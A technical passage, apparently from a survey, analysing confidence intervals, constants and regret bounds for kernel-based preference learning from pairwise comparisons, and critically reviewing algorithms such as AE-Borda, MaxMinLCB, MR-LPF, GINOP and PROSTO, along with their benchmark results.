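Another gambling argument justifies likelihood-ratio sets. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each label before seeing it. We divide the probability the forecaster gave to the observed sequence by its probability under the true reward function. This ratio never grows on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. We can therefore compute the ratio for any candidate reward function and reject the candidate if the ratio reaches 20. For a single pair, if the forecaster always predicts a win with probability (wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2), we can reject an even match after eight straight wins. The calculation does not use κ. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) builds sets from such ratios and extends them to an RKHS, where we can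 find the upper limit at one point by solving a tractable optimisation problem with one more unknown than there are data points.

Wenjie Xu and colleagues compare each function with the best fit, which was itself chosen using the labels. Their threshold must therefore grow with the number of distinguishable functions in the RKHS. Pásztor and colleagues calculate that the resulting bound on the width is looser than their own by a factor that increases with the number of comparisons.

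*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses the same type of set and gives an explicit threshold. For rewards in [−5, 5], the threshold is at least 660 times a logarithm that exceeds 4. A function that rates all options as equal has a log-likelihood that is log 2 ≈ 0.69 lower per comparison than perfect prediction. At δ = 0.05, this function would stay in the set for more than 5,000 comparisons, even if every label were perfectly predictable. So although the set's definition doesn't involve κ, the proven threshold is still far too large to be useful with small samples.

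### What a large κ costs

For rewards in [−5, 5], with B = 5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the fixed-data multiplier is

¼[5 + ½√(2 × 22,028 × log 40)] ≈ 51.6.

When a probability is estimated as ½ and the half-width of its interval is ½ or more, the interval includes every value from 0 to 1. The table shows how many times people would have to compare the same two unrelated options to bring the half-width below ½, and to bring it down to 0.1.

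| Largest reward difference | κ | Multiplier | Comparisons for 0.5 | Comparisons for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,028 | 51.6 | 235 million | 5.9 billion |
| 7.1 | 1,180 | 12.9 | 790,000 | 20 million |
| 5 | 150 | 5.4 | 18,000 | 440,000 |
| About 1 | 6 | 2.1 | 100 | 2,600 |

The second row applies to kernels that are never negative, and even its comparison counts are impractically large for human labels. By contrast, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the share of comparisons that one option wins requires 8 comparisons for a half-width of 0.5 and 185 for 0.1. Tuning λ doesn't help in the first row, because λ cancels out of the main term.

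Most of the excess is an artefact of the proof. To convert noise into an error in reward, the proof divides by the slope of the link function, using its minimum value, 1/κ. To convert reward back to probability, it multiplies by the slope, using its maximum value, ¼. For repeated comparisons of one pair, both steps involve the same slope, so it should cancel. Using the two extremes instead makes the interval κ/4 times too wide, or about 5,500 times in the first row, and the number of comparisons required grows with the square of that factor.

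With many different pairs, the cancellation is only partial. A system that learns about a close contest from lopsided comparisons of other options is using labels with little information. Some dependence on the slopes is then genuine, but it should involve the slopes at the pairs people compared, not the worst slope anywhere.

Kayal and colleagues use this in their algorithm, which discards weak options after each round. Once all remaining pairs have win probabilities between ¼ and ¾, κ can be set to 6, as in the last row. But the first round must use the original κ. Their condition requires a half-width of ⅛ by the end of that round. When κ is 22,028, the formula above gives at least 3.8 billion comparisons to reach that half-width, even with only one pair to consider. Because the first round receives only about the square root of the total budget, the guarantee without κ requires a total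 of more than 10^19 comparisons.

### Weighting comparisons by their own slope

A better width formula gives each comparison its own slope. Let W be the diagonal matrix of the slopes ρ′(Δ_n(q_i)) at the estimated differences. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a width proportional to

σ̃_n²(q) = k_D(q, q) − k_n(q)ᵀ(K_n + λW⁻¹)⁻¹k_n(q).

The only change is to replace λκ with λ divided by the slope of comparison i. An even contest has slope ¼, so it counts 5,500 times as much as it did with κ = 22,028. A contest that one side wins 99.3% of the time has slope 1/150. But σ̃_n depends on the answers through the estimate, so a team can no longer compute it for a planned set of comparisons before collecting labels.

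The multiplier also needs new theory. Metelli and colleagues explain that the standard self-normalised bound cannot supply it, because that bound measures noise with all comparisons weighted equally, and converting from this measure to errors in the reward function introduces a factor of κ. Weighting each comparison by the variance of its label avoids the conversion, because the variance of a win-or-loss label equals the slope of the logistic function. This weighting requires the Bernstein-type bound described earlier.

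A smaller factor remains, because the slope at the fitted difference may differ from the slope at the true one. The logistic curve's slope changes by at most a factor e^t over a distance t, so the average slope between two points is at least 1/(1 + t) times the slope at either end. With B = 5, the true and fitted differences both lie between −10 and 10, so t is at most 20 and the factor 1 + t is at most 21. This factor grows linearly with the range of rewards, while κ grows exponentially.

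Metelli and colleagues prove their result for labels on single options, but the dueling kernel extends it to pairs. The published constants are large enough to offset much of the benefit. For an evenly matched pair and the settings above, a half-width of 0.1 would still take roughly 500 million comparisons, down from 5.9 billion. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), in which people compare whole sequences of actions, cites this sharper bound but uses a simpler special case that keeps κ as a factor.

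With slope weighting, the main term in Ben Yahmed and colleagues' regret bound depends on the slope at the best option compared with itself, which is always ¼. They conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. This holds only in the long run, because a second term still contains κ. For a kernel, that term is of order κγ_n³. With κ = 22,028 and γ_n = 10, it exceeds the main term until about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

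### A test with the same selection rule

If least squares wastes samples, a system that uses it should lose more reward, all else equal. Pásztor and colleagues tested this on seven standard optimisation problems, each with 100 options and rewards scaled to [−3, 3]. They compared GP-UCB, which estimates win probabilities by ridge regression, with LGP-UCB, which selects options the same way but uses kernel logistic regression. The table shows the total win probability lost over 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors.

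| Test function | LGP-UCB (logistic) | GP-UCB (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 24.0 ± 1.5 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| Branin | 75.2 ± 17.5 | 44.8 ± 2.8 |
| Eggholder | 167.1 ± 31.3 | 152.3 ± 4.3 |
| Hölder | 57.4 ± 10.2 | 150.4 ± 9.6 |
| Matyas | 36.6 ± 8.8 | 50.2 ± 2.1 |
| Michalewicz | 283.9 ± 3.6 | 175.5 ± 2.9 |
| Rosenbrock | 8.9 ± 0.3 | 26.1 ± 0.9 |

The paper's main text features the Ackley function, where logistic regression cuts the loss by three quarters. Logistic regression is clearly better on three of the seven functions (Ackley, Hölder and Rosenbrock), and ridge regression is clearly better on one (Michalewicz). The differences on the other three are less than two standard errors. Summed over all seven functions, the losses are 653 and 696.

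Two further baselines suggest that the kernel matters more than the link function. An algorithm that treated all options as unrelated lost 480 on Ackley and did worse than both kernel methods on every function. Logistic regression with a linear reward function lost 1,810 on Ackley. It had the right link function, but no linear function resembles Ackley's surface, which has many local peaks.

The experiment doesn't test the proven intervals, because both algorithms used a multiplier of 1. With B = 3 and λ = 1, the theorem's multiplier would be at least 8. The researchers also tuned two more settings for LGP-UCB than for GP-UCB. Each label was for a single option, as if it always faced the same opponent with reward zero. The comparison therefore leaves out the noise that random opponents would add to ridge regression on win rates, which is probably that method's largest disadvantage.

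### Credible intervals from a Gaussian process

Bayesian preference learning with kernels predates all of these confidence intervals. In 2005 Chu and Ghahramani put a Gaussian process prior on the reward function and modelled choices with Gaussian noise, as Thurstone had done. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes their model. If each perceived reward has noise with standard deviation s, the probability of preferring x to x′ is Φ((r(x) − r(x′))/(√2·s)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

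The posterior is not Gaussian, because the labels are wins and losses. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes its exact form under this model, which is a skewed version of a Gaussian. Most users approximate the posterior. *DT-PBO* (2025) lists the usual methods: the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian at the posterior's peak and matches its curvature there; expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian in a different way; and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses the Laplace approximation to help people find the language model they like best by comparing models.

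With the logistic link function, this method is very close to the frequentist one. If the prior covariance is k/λ, the posterior peaks at the penalised estimate Δ_n, and the Laplace variance of a reward difference is σ̃_n²(q)/λ. The two intervals then have the same centre and the same slope-weighted shape, but differ in the multiplier, which is 1.96 for a 95% credible interval. After 100 comparisons of two evenly matched, unrelated options with λ = 1, the credible interval is ±0.39 for the reward difference, or about ±0.10 for the win probability. A standard analysis of 100 coin tosses would give a similar width, while the guaranteed intervals would need millions of times as many comparisons to be this narrow.

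But the credible interval depends on the prior, and the approximation adds error. If one option beats another ten times out of ten, the Laplace interval for the reward difference runs from 0.5 to 3.8, while numerical integration of the exact posterior gives about 0.8 to 4.1. Ten straight wins are strong evidence against small differences but hardly any evidence against large ones, so the posterior is skewed, and the Laplace approximation can't represent this because it is symmetric around the peak. One-sided records are common in preference data, so the approximation is worth checking against sampling where the upper end of the interval matters.

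### What ridge regression keeps

Ridge regression on win rates keeps its closed-form solution and has a confidence interval that doesn't involve κ and that a real study can make narrow. It also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Logistic regression does, so it estimates a reward function even when the choices contradict each other and no such function exists.

Kernel ridge regression has this advantage only when win rates are enough. Converting win rates to rewards requires the constant L₁, which can be nearly as large as κ. Kernel ridge regression also needs randomly chosen opponents, which a dataset of comparisons chosen by somebody else may not contain. Logistic regression can use such a dataset as it is.

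Ridge regression can also be run on pairs. The centred label y − ½ has mean ρ(Δ(q)) − ½ for any pair, however the system chose the opponent, so the least-squares intervals apply without κ. Pásztor and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm by Kirschner and Krause that estimates pair probabilities in this way. The dueling kernel is unsuitable here because its functions are differences, and probabilities don't add up like differences. With rewards 0, 1 and 2, the centred probability is 0.23 for each neighbouring pair but 0.38 for the outer pair, not the sum of 0.46. A product kernel such as k(x₁, x₂)k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′)k(x₁′, x₂) allows for this, and even for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, the regression then has to learn a general function of two options instead of one reward function, so the information gain grows faster and each label gives less information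 about other pairs.

A system that must choose between two particular answers often needs only an interval on their win probability, and regression on pairs provides one with usable constants. If the system needs the size of a reward difference, for example to weigh a better answer against a higher cost, it has to rely on a link function.

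## Using the intervals to choose comparisons and policies

With an interval for every option, a system can choose which comparison to request next and which option to return as its final choice. AE-Borda, the algorithm of Mehta and colleagues, does both with ridge regression on win rates. Later algorithms use logistic regression instead and choose both options in each comparison.

### Asking where the best choice is least certain

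AE-Borda works with contexts c, such as questions, and actions a, such as answers. After t comparisons, the interval for the win rate of action a in context c runs from ℓ_t(c, a) = μ_t − β_tσ_t to u_t(c, a) = μ_t + β_tσ_t. The algorithm starts with some random comparisons and then repeats three steps:

1. In each context, find the highest upper end and the highest lower end of any action's interval. Choose the context where these two numbers differ most.
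2. In that context, choose the action with the highest upper end.
3. Draw an opponent uniformly at random, ask a person to compare the two, and refit the regression.

When the budget runs out, the system returns for each context the action with the highest lower end from any round.

Suppose one question has two answers with win-rate intervals of 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.7, and another has two answers with intervals of 0.6 to 0.8 and 0 to 0.6. The difference in step 1 is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the first question and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the second, so the system asks about the first. It doesn't ask about the answer with the widest interval, 0 to 0.6, because even if that answer's win rate were 0.6, it would be no better than the other answer to the same question, whose interval starts at 0.6.

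### From interval widths to a guarantee

The guarantee covers the worst context. It limits how much lower the returned action's reward can be than the best action's, whichever context comes up. Suppose all the intervals are valid. In any round t, the returned action's shortfall in win rate in context c is at most

G_t(c) = max_a u_t(c, a) − max_a ℓ_t(c, a).

This holds because the best action's win rate is at most the highest upper end, and the returned action's win rate is at least the highest lower end.

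The system chose the context c_t with the largest G_t, so G_t(c) ≤ G_t(c_t) for every other context c. Within c_t, it chose the action a_t whose interval has the highest upper end. The highest lower end in c_t is at least the lower end of a_t's interval, so G_t(c_t) is at most the width of that interval, 2β_tσ_t(x_t), where x_t = (c_t, a_t).

The shortfall is therefore at most 2β_tσ_t(x_t) in every round, and so at most the average of these widths over T rounds. Since β_t never decreases, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

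(1/T) Σ 2β_tσ_t(x_t) ≤ (2β_T/√T) · √(Σ σ_t²(x_t)).

The information gain limits the sum of variances. It is at least ½ Σ log(1 + σ_t²(x_t)/λ), and when k(x, x) ≤ 1, each σ_t² is at most log(1 + σ_t²/λ)/log(1 + 1/λ), because the logarithm is concave. The sum is therefore at most 2γ_T/log(1 + 1/λ). Multiplying by L₁ converts the shortfall in win rate to a shortfall in reward:

shortfall in reward ≤ 2L₁β_T √(2γ_T/(T log(1 + 1/λ))).

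The multiplier β_T is of order B + √γ_T, so the bound is of order L₁(B√γ_T + γ_T)/√T. Mehta and colleagues print L₁(B + γ_T)/√T, leaving out logarithmic factors, but their proof gives B√γ_T in place of B. The relative difference vanishes as γ_T grows with B fixed, but at B = 5 and γ_T = 10 the sum in brackets is about 26 in the proof's version and 15 in the printed one.

For a linear kernel on d coordinates, γ_T grows like d log T, and for the squared exponential kernel it grows like (log T)^(d+1), so the bound goes to zero in both cases. For a Matérn kernel, γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), and the bound goes to zero only if 2ν > d.

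The constants matter at realistic sample sizes. With B = 1, R = ½, λ = 0.25, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 10, the bound on the shortfall in win rate is 1.9 after 500 comparisons, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 185,000 comparisons. Reducing the bound on the shortfall in reward to 0.1 takes L₁² times as many.

### A test with a different model

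Mehta and colleagues tested the selection rule on 10 random reward functions with one-dimensional contexts and actions. Each run began with 25 random comparisons and ended at 500. The two baselines were Uniform-Borda, which chose contexts and actions at random, and UCB-Borda, which chose contexts at random but took the action whose confidence interval had the highest upper end. All three methods used the same pessimistic rule to choose their final actions, so they differed only in how they collected data.

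AE-Borda had the lowest regret in both the median and the worst context. UCB-Borda differs from it only in how it chooses contexts, so its higher regret supports choosing contexts by uncertainty.

However, the test doesn't check the theorem, because the code did not use ridge regression. It used GPyTorch's Bernoulli Gaussian process classifier, which passes a Gaussian process through a link function and approximates the posterior. That model lacks both the closed-form estimate and the interval from the proof. The test also used only ten functions with one-dimensional inputs, which is a small and easy sample.

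### Choosing both options

AE-Borda draws its opponents at random because ridge regression on win rates requires it. Logistic regression doesn't require random opponents, so a system that uses it can choose two strong options and learn from a close comparison.

Algorithms of this kind usually try to keep the total regret over T comparisons low, and don't judge only the final choice. Pásztor and colleagues define the regret of one comparison between x and x′ as

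½[P(x* preferred to x) + P(x* preferred to x′) − 1],

where x* is the best option. This is zero when both options are as good as x*, and never more than ½.

The MaxMinLCB algorithm treats the choice of which two options to compare as a game between a leader and a follower. It first discards every option that, according to the intervals, loses to some other option more than half the time. For each remaining option x, the follower picks the opponent x′ that minimizes the lower end of the interval for P(x preferred to x′). The leader, anticipating this reply, picks the x for which that minimum is highest.

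Suppose three options remain, with these intervals:

| Pair | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 0.35 to 0.70 |
| A against C | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| B against C | 0.40 to 0.85 |

A's lowest lower end is 0.35, against B. B's is 0.30, against A, because A may win up to 70% of the time. C's is 0.10, also against A. The leader therefore picks A and the follower picks B, so a person compares the two strongest candidates. Solving such games exactly can be very slow when there are many options, but with a list of 100 options the system can check every pair.

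Wenjie Xu and colleagues' POP-BO algorithm is simpler. It keeps one option from the previous comparison and pairs it with the option whose probability of beating it has the highest upper bound.

GINOP, from Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses the two options together by maximising

r̂(x) + r̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where r̂ is the estimated reward and ω(x, x′) is the width of the range of reward differences that remain plausible. The rule favours two good options whose difference is uncertain. An option's difference from itself is always zero, so ω(x, x) = 0 and the system has little reason to compare an option with itself early on.

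A short argument shows why this rule keeps regret low. The system could have replaced x′ with the best option x*. Since it didn't,

r̂(x*) − r̂(x′) + ω(x*, x) ≤ ω(x, x′),

and the same inequality holds with x and x′ exchanged. When the intervals are valid, the true advantage of x* over x is at most r̂(x*) − r̂(x) + ω(x*, x), and likewise for x′. Adding these two bounds and using both inequalities shows that the average of the two shortfalls in reward is at most ω(x, x′). A comparison can be costly only if it is also informative.

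### Rounds of measurement and elimination

MR-LPF, the algorithm of Kayal and colleagues, divides the comparison budget into rounds. Within a round, it always requests a comparison of the pair with the largest σ_n, which it can compute without that round's labels. At the end of the round, it fits a logistic regression to that round's labels alone. It then discards every option x whose interval against some remaining option x′ shows that x wins less than half the time.

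The first round has √T comparisons, and each later round has √(NT), where N is the length of the previous round. With a budget of T = 2,000, the rounds have 45, 300, 775 and 880 comparisons. The last round ends early when the budget runs out.

These lengths make the regret bound roughly equal across rounds. More data never increase σ_n, and the system always picks the pair with the largest value. After N comparisons, σ_n is therefore at most a constant times √(γ_T/N) for every remaining pair. Any option that survives the round loses to the best option with probability at most ½ + 2βσ_n. In the next round, with √(NT) comparisons, the regret is then at most of order

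√(NT) · β√(γ_T/N) = β√(γ_T T).

The number of rounds grows only like log log T, so the total has nearly the same order.

Kayal and colleagues use the multiplier for fixed data because the choice of pairs within a round does not depend on that round's labels. The adaptive multiplier would add another factor of √γ_T, giving γ_T√T.

The rounds also remove κ from the bound for long horizons, because the later rounds compare only closely matched options, for which 6 can replace κ. But the theorem applies only with a very large number of comparisons, more than 10^19 for rewards in [−5, 5].

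The theorem's proof also has two weaknesses. It relies on the fixed-data interval for logistic regression, which has the gap described earlier. The value 6 also accounts only for the slopes at the true reward differences, while the interval requires a bound on the slopes between the true and fitted differences. Using the adaptive interval within each round would avoid the gap, but would bring back the factor √γ_T.

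### Comparing the regret bounds

The table gives the bounds without constant or logarithmic factors. The last two columns show how the bounds grow for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 on inputs with two and four coordinates.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Two coordinates | Four coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | κ²γ_T√T | T^0.79 | T^0.94 |
| POP-BO | (γ_T T)^(3/4) | T^0.96 | Faster than T |
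| MR-LPF | √(γ_T T), for T large enough | T^0.64 | T^0.72 |
| GINOP | γ_T√T + κγ_T³ | T^0.86 | Faster than T |

MR-LPF is the only one of the four whose bound grows more slowly than T for every Matérn kernel. The term κγ_T³ can keep GINOP's bound from doing so. Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume ν > 3d/2, which makes this term eventually smaller than γ_T√T, but neither column meets that condition. Kayal and colleagues note that Wenjie Xu and colleagues do not state how their bound depends on κ, so κ may still affect the POP-BO bound even though it doesn't appear in that row.

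GINOP and POP-BO measure regret in reward, whereas the other two measure it in win probability. With reward differences of up to 10, a shortfall in reward is between 4 and 20 times the corresponding shortfall in win probability. The factor is smaller than κ because regret compares each option with the best one, and the logistic curve is steepest where two options have equal reward.

### Benchmark results

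Pásztor and colleagues ran six selection rules for 2,000 comparisons on the seven test functions they had used to compare logistic and ridge regression. All the rules used the same confidence intervals, so they differed only in how they chose pairs. The table shows total regret for three of the rules, averaged over 20 seeds, with standard errors. MultiSBM chooses pairs the same way as POP-BO, and MaxInP always picks the most uncertain pair among the options that could still be best.

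| Test function | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | MaxInP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 120 ± 1 |
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 340 ± 2 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 230 ± 34 |
| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 204 ± 20 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 136 ± 6 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 260 ± 40 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 109 ± 2 |

In the table, MaxMinLCB is clearly better than MultiSBM on Ackley and Eggholder and worse on Matyas, and the other four differences are no larger than about one standard error. Summed over the seven functions, the regrets are 704 for MaxMinLCB and 710 for MultiSBM. These results don't support the claim by Pásztor and colleagues that MaxMinLCB consistently outperforms the other rules, although it did have the lowest average regret on a set of restaurant reviews. The game may help on functions with many local peaks, as they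 suggest, but keeping a recent option and challenging it works about as well overall.

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on three functions drawn from known kernels, the Ackley function and the restaurant reviews, with 60 runs per problem. MR-LPF had lower average regret on all five problems. Its regret stayed high during each round and dropped sharply at the end of the round, when the algorithm discarded weak options.

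Both algorithms used a multiplier of 1 on the synthetic functions, and Kayal and colleagues tuned it for the restaurants, so neither algorithm used the multiplier from its theorem. On Ackley, with reward differences of up to 3 and λ = 0.05, the theoretical multiplier for a single pair at 95% confidence would be more than 7 in the first round. The experiment shows that measuring in rounds can work well with much narrower intervals than the theory allows.

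Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested the algorithms on Ackley with 30 options, 2,000 comparisons and 20 trials. GINOP had clearly lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, and about the same as MR-LPF. Two research groups have now found MR-LPF ahead of MaxMinLCB on this function. This is surprising because MaxInP, which also picks the most uncertain pair among the remaining options, did so badly. MR-LPF's fixed rounds may explain the difference, but so may the settings, and nobody has yet tested all these algorithms together under the same settings.

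### Are comparisons as efficient as ratings?

Kayal and colleagues conclude that finding a nearly optimal option takes the same order of samples with preference labels as with numerical ratings, even though a label contains only one bit and a rating can show how good an option is. For a Matérn kernel, MR-LPF needs about ε^(−2−d/ν) comparisons to find an option that loses to the best one with probability at most ½ + ε. With ν = 5/2 and two coordinates, halving ε takes about seven times as many comparisons. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved in 2017 that the number of numerical ratings required grows at the same rate.

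To connect the two problems, Kayal and colleagues imagine a learner that receives a rating for each of two options, equal to the reward plus Gumbel noise. If the learner records only which rating is higher, the result is exactly a Bradley–Terry label. Any method for comparisons could therefore run on ratings, using two per comparison, so comparisons can't reduce the number of samples needed by more than half.

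The 2017 proof assumes Gaussian noise rather than Gumbel noise, so they offer the argument as an informal justification, not a proof, that MR-LPF is optimal. This gap looks fixable, because lower bounds of this type depend on how well an observation distinguishes two slightly different reward functions, and a preference label does so no better than a measurement of the reward difference with Gaussian noise of variance 4.

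The upper bound is the weaker half of the argument, because MR-LPF's proof has problems and requires a large budget. GINOP supports the same conclusion with a different argument. For linear rewards, its regret is of order d√T, which matches a known lower bound, plus a term κd³ that grows with T only through logarithmic factors. But for kernels, its main term γ_T√T is larger than MR-LPF's by a factor of √γ_T.

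Even where the orders match, the constants can differ greatly. With Gumbel noise, n pairs of ratings can estimate a reward difference with a variance of about 2/n. For evenly matched options, n comparisons give a variance of about 4/n, so each comparison is worth half a pair of ratings. At a reward difference of 5, the variance is about 150/n, so each comparison is worth about 1/75 of a pair. The claim of equal efficiency therefore depends on quickly reaching comparisons between closely matched options, and the terms with κ in the theorems measure how long that could take in the worst case. The calculation also assumes that people can give ratings on a consistent scale. When they can't, comparisons may be better despite these constants.

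### Choosing a policy from past choices

Often a system has only a record of past choices and cannot ask for more. It can still use its intervals by picking the option with the highest lower end, as AE-Borda does in its last step. Let x̂ be that option. Its reward is at least its own lower end, which is at least the lower end for x*. The lower end for x* is in turn at most one full interval width below r(x*), so

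r(x*) − r(x̂) ≤ 2βσ_n(x*).

Only the uncertainty at the best option enters this bound. The data can leave bad options almost unexplored without weakening it.

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply this principle to decisions that unfold over several steps. Their data record the action a person took in each situation over H steps, and their algorithm, DCPPO, infers the person's rewards from them. They assume the person chooses action a in situation s with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)), where the value Q(s, a) is the reward for that action plus the rewards the person expects afterwards. With two available actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to values.

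The algorithm has three stages:

1. Kernel logistic regression estimates the values from the observed choices.
2. For each recorded step, the algorithm subtracts the estimated value of the next situation from the value of the action taken. What remains is a noisy estimate of the reward for that step, and kernel ridge regression smooths these estimates into a reward function.
3. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm estimates the total future reward of each action, subtracts a penalty proportional to σ_n, and picks the action with the highest result.

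A person's choices determine the values of actions in each situation only up to a constant. Li and colleagues set this constant by assuming that one reference action has value zero in every situation. In their kernel analysis, the person does not discount future rewards, so a wrong constant cancels over the sequence of steps and doesn't affect which policy is best.

The guarantee only requires the data to cover the situations and actions of the best policy. For linear rewards, the shortfall decreases like 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded sequences, the same rate as if the learner could observe the rewards. The result is weaker for rougher functions. With a Matérn kernel on two coordinates, the bound goes to zero only when ν is above about 3.6, even under the most favourable version of the assumptions.

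Their bound also contains a factor e^H. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, values range up to H, so this factor plays the same role as κ. At H = 10 it is about 22,000, and the number of sequences needed grows with its square. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

### One label for a whole trajectory

People can also compare whole trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that two policies produce. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* studies the case where the person gives one label per pair and the system never observes the reward for an individual step. In each episode, the system runs two policies from the same starting point, and the label follows the Bradley–Terry model applied to the difference in total reward.

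The dueling kernel extends to comparisons between trajectories. Each trajectory becomes the sum of the kernel copies for its steps, and a comparison becomes the difference between two such sums. Kernel logistic regression on these differences estimates the reward of a single step. The label depends on one step alone if the trajectories differ only there, but if they differ at many steps, the system has to combine labels from overlapping trajectories to estimate each step's reward.

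Choosing which trajectories to compare is harder. The algorithms above add an uncertainty bonus to each candidate, but a trajectory's uncertainty depends on all its steps together, and chance affects where each action leads. So the system can't compute the bonus before the episode begins.

The paper's algorithm, PROSTO, adds a random function to the estimated reward instead. It draws this function from a Gaussian process whose covariance matches the uncertainty in the reward estimate, multiplied by β². The system can evaluate the function one step at a time, and for any fixed trajectory the values add up to a random number. The standard deviation of that number is βσ_n, the same size as the bonus the system could not compute in advance. The sum exceeds one standard deviation about 16% of the time, so uncertain trajectories regularly score high enough to be tried. PROSTO uses ridge regression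 with an ordinary bonus for the effects of actions, which the system does observe at every step.

The random function complicates the proof because draws from a Gaussian process are too rough to belong to the RKHS. The proof shows that, with high probability, each draw is very close to an RKHS function whose norm is bounded. It also uses penalties that grow with the number of episodes K, which keeps the estimated functions simple enough for the intervals to hold.

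PROSTO is the first algorithm for this problem whose regret provably grows more slowly than K for every Matérn kernel, and its running time is polynomial in K. But with ν = 5/2, the regret bound still grows like K^0.80 for two coordinates and K^0.89 for four. At those rates, halving the average loss per episode would take about 33 times as many episodes with two coordinates and about 660 times as many with four. A bound that grows like √K would require only four times as many. It is not known whether any algorithm can do better than PROSTO. The methods with the best known rates for numerical rewards divide the space of situations into small regions, which doesn't work when one label covers a trajectory that crosses many of them.

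The bound is also proportional to κ, which now depends on the length of the trajectory. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H, so κ is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. With two coordinates and 10 steps, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 10^29 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Comparing segments of three steps would reduce κ to 22, but people would have to judge each segment without seeing what it leads to.

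## When the norm bound, the kernel or the preference model is wrong

The interval for a win rate assumes that f_r has norm at most B under the chosen kernel and that each label has expected value f_r, regardless of what happened earlier. An interval for a reward also assumes a link function, usually the Bradley–Terry model. The posterior deviation σ_n doesn't depend on the labels, so the intervals don't widen when one of these assumptions fails.

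### A norm bound that is too small

Suppose people have compared the 100 paraphrases from the earlier example, which have similarity 0.99, so often that the regression has learned their common win rate of 70%. Another paraphrase, just as similar to the rest, leaves out a crucial "not" and would win 5% of the time, but nobody has judged it. With B = 1 and a multiplier of 3.7, its interval is 0.70 ± 0.37, which excludes the true 5%. More labels on the other paraphrases wouldn't help, because σ_n at the new one has already reached its floor of about 0.10. B is too small, since only a function with norm at least 4.6 can fall from 70% to 5% between options this similar. With B = 5, the half-width is 0.78, so the interval contains the true win rate but also every other possible one.

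Engineers have the same problem in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a machine by trial and may only try settings whose confidence interval lies above a safety threshold. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can at present derive a reliable norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. The longer study behind their paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), reviews the known formulas for the norm. Those that use a function's values at finitely many points generally give only lower bounds. Others express the norm as an integral that weights high frequencies heavily, which shows what the norm penalises but doesn't give engineers a way to turn "performance changes smoothly" into a number. Deriving a bound is even harder for preferences, because no physical laws describe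 what people prefer.

The study ran SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, 10,000 times per setting on a function of norm 10. The permitted failure rate was 1%.

| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2, as in some existing software | 2,862 |
| From the theorem, with B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From the theorem, with the true norm | 0 |

All these runs used one function, and the failure rate varies greatly between functions. In a separate test on 100 functions, intervals with a multiplier of 2 failed at one or more points in 27% of datasets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. They must have failed almost always for some functions and hardly ever for others. The data in that test covered only a quarter of the range checked. Far from the data, the interval is 0 ± 2, which a function of norm 10 can easily leave. A centred win rate always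 lies between −½ and ½, so it stays inside that interval. Intervals for win rates can instead fail close to the data, where they are narrow, if one option differs sharply from its neighbours.

Setting the norm bound B too high also causes problems. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran SafeOpt on a function of norm 5. With B = 1 it made unsafe choices, and with B = 25 it was so cautious that it didn't find the best setting in the trials allowed.

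### Estimating the norm from data

Labels can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because the function can still vary freely between labelled options. A method that estimates B must therefore replace the assumed bound with another assumption.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts from the norm of the fitted function, which tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate. A small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, extrapolates from this norm to estimate the bound B. The method then generates many random functions that pass through the data, up to noise, and accepts B only if B is at least their average norm plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The new assumption is that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions.

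In an example with a true norm of 1, the accepted B had to exceed 5.71 after 5 observations, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The data had little effect on the first threshold. Each random function is a sum of 100 kernel copies with most weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so its norm is about √(100/3) ≈ 5.8 before any data. A narrower range of weights would have given a smaller B from the same data. A user most needs protection when the true norm is very large, the data are few and the range of weights is too small, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail then.

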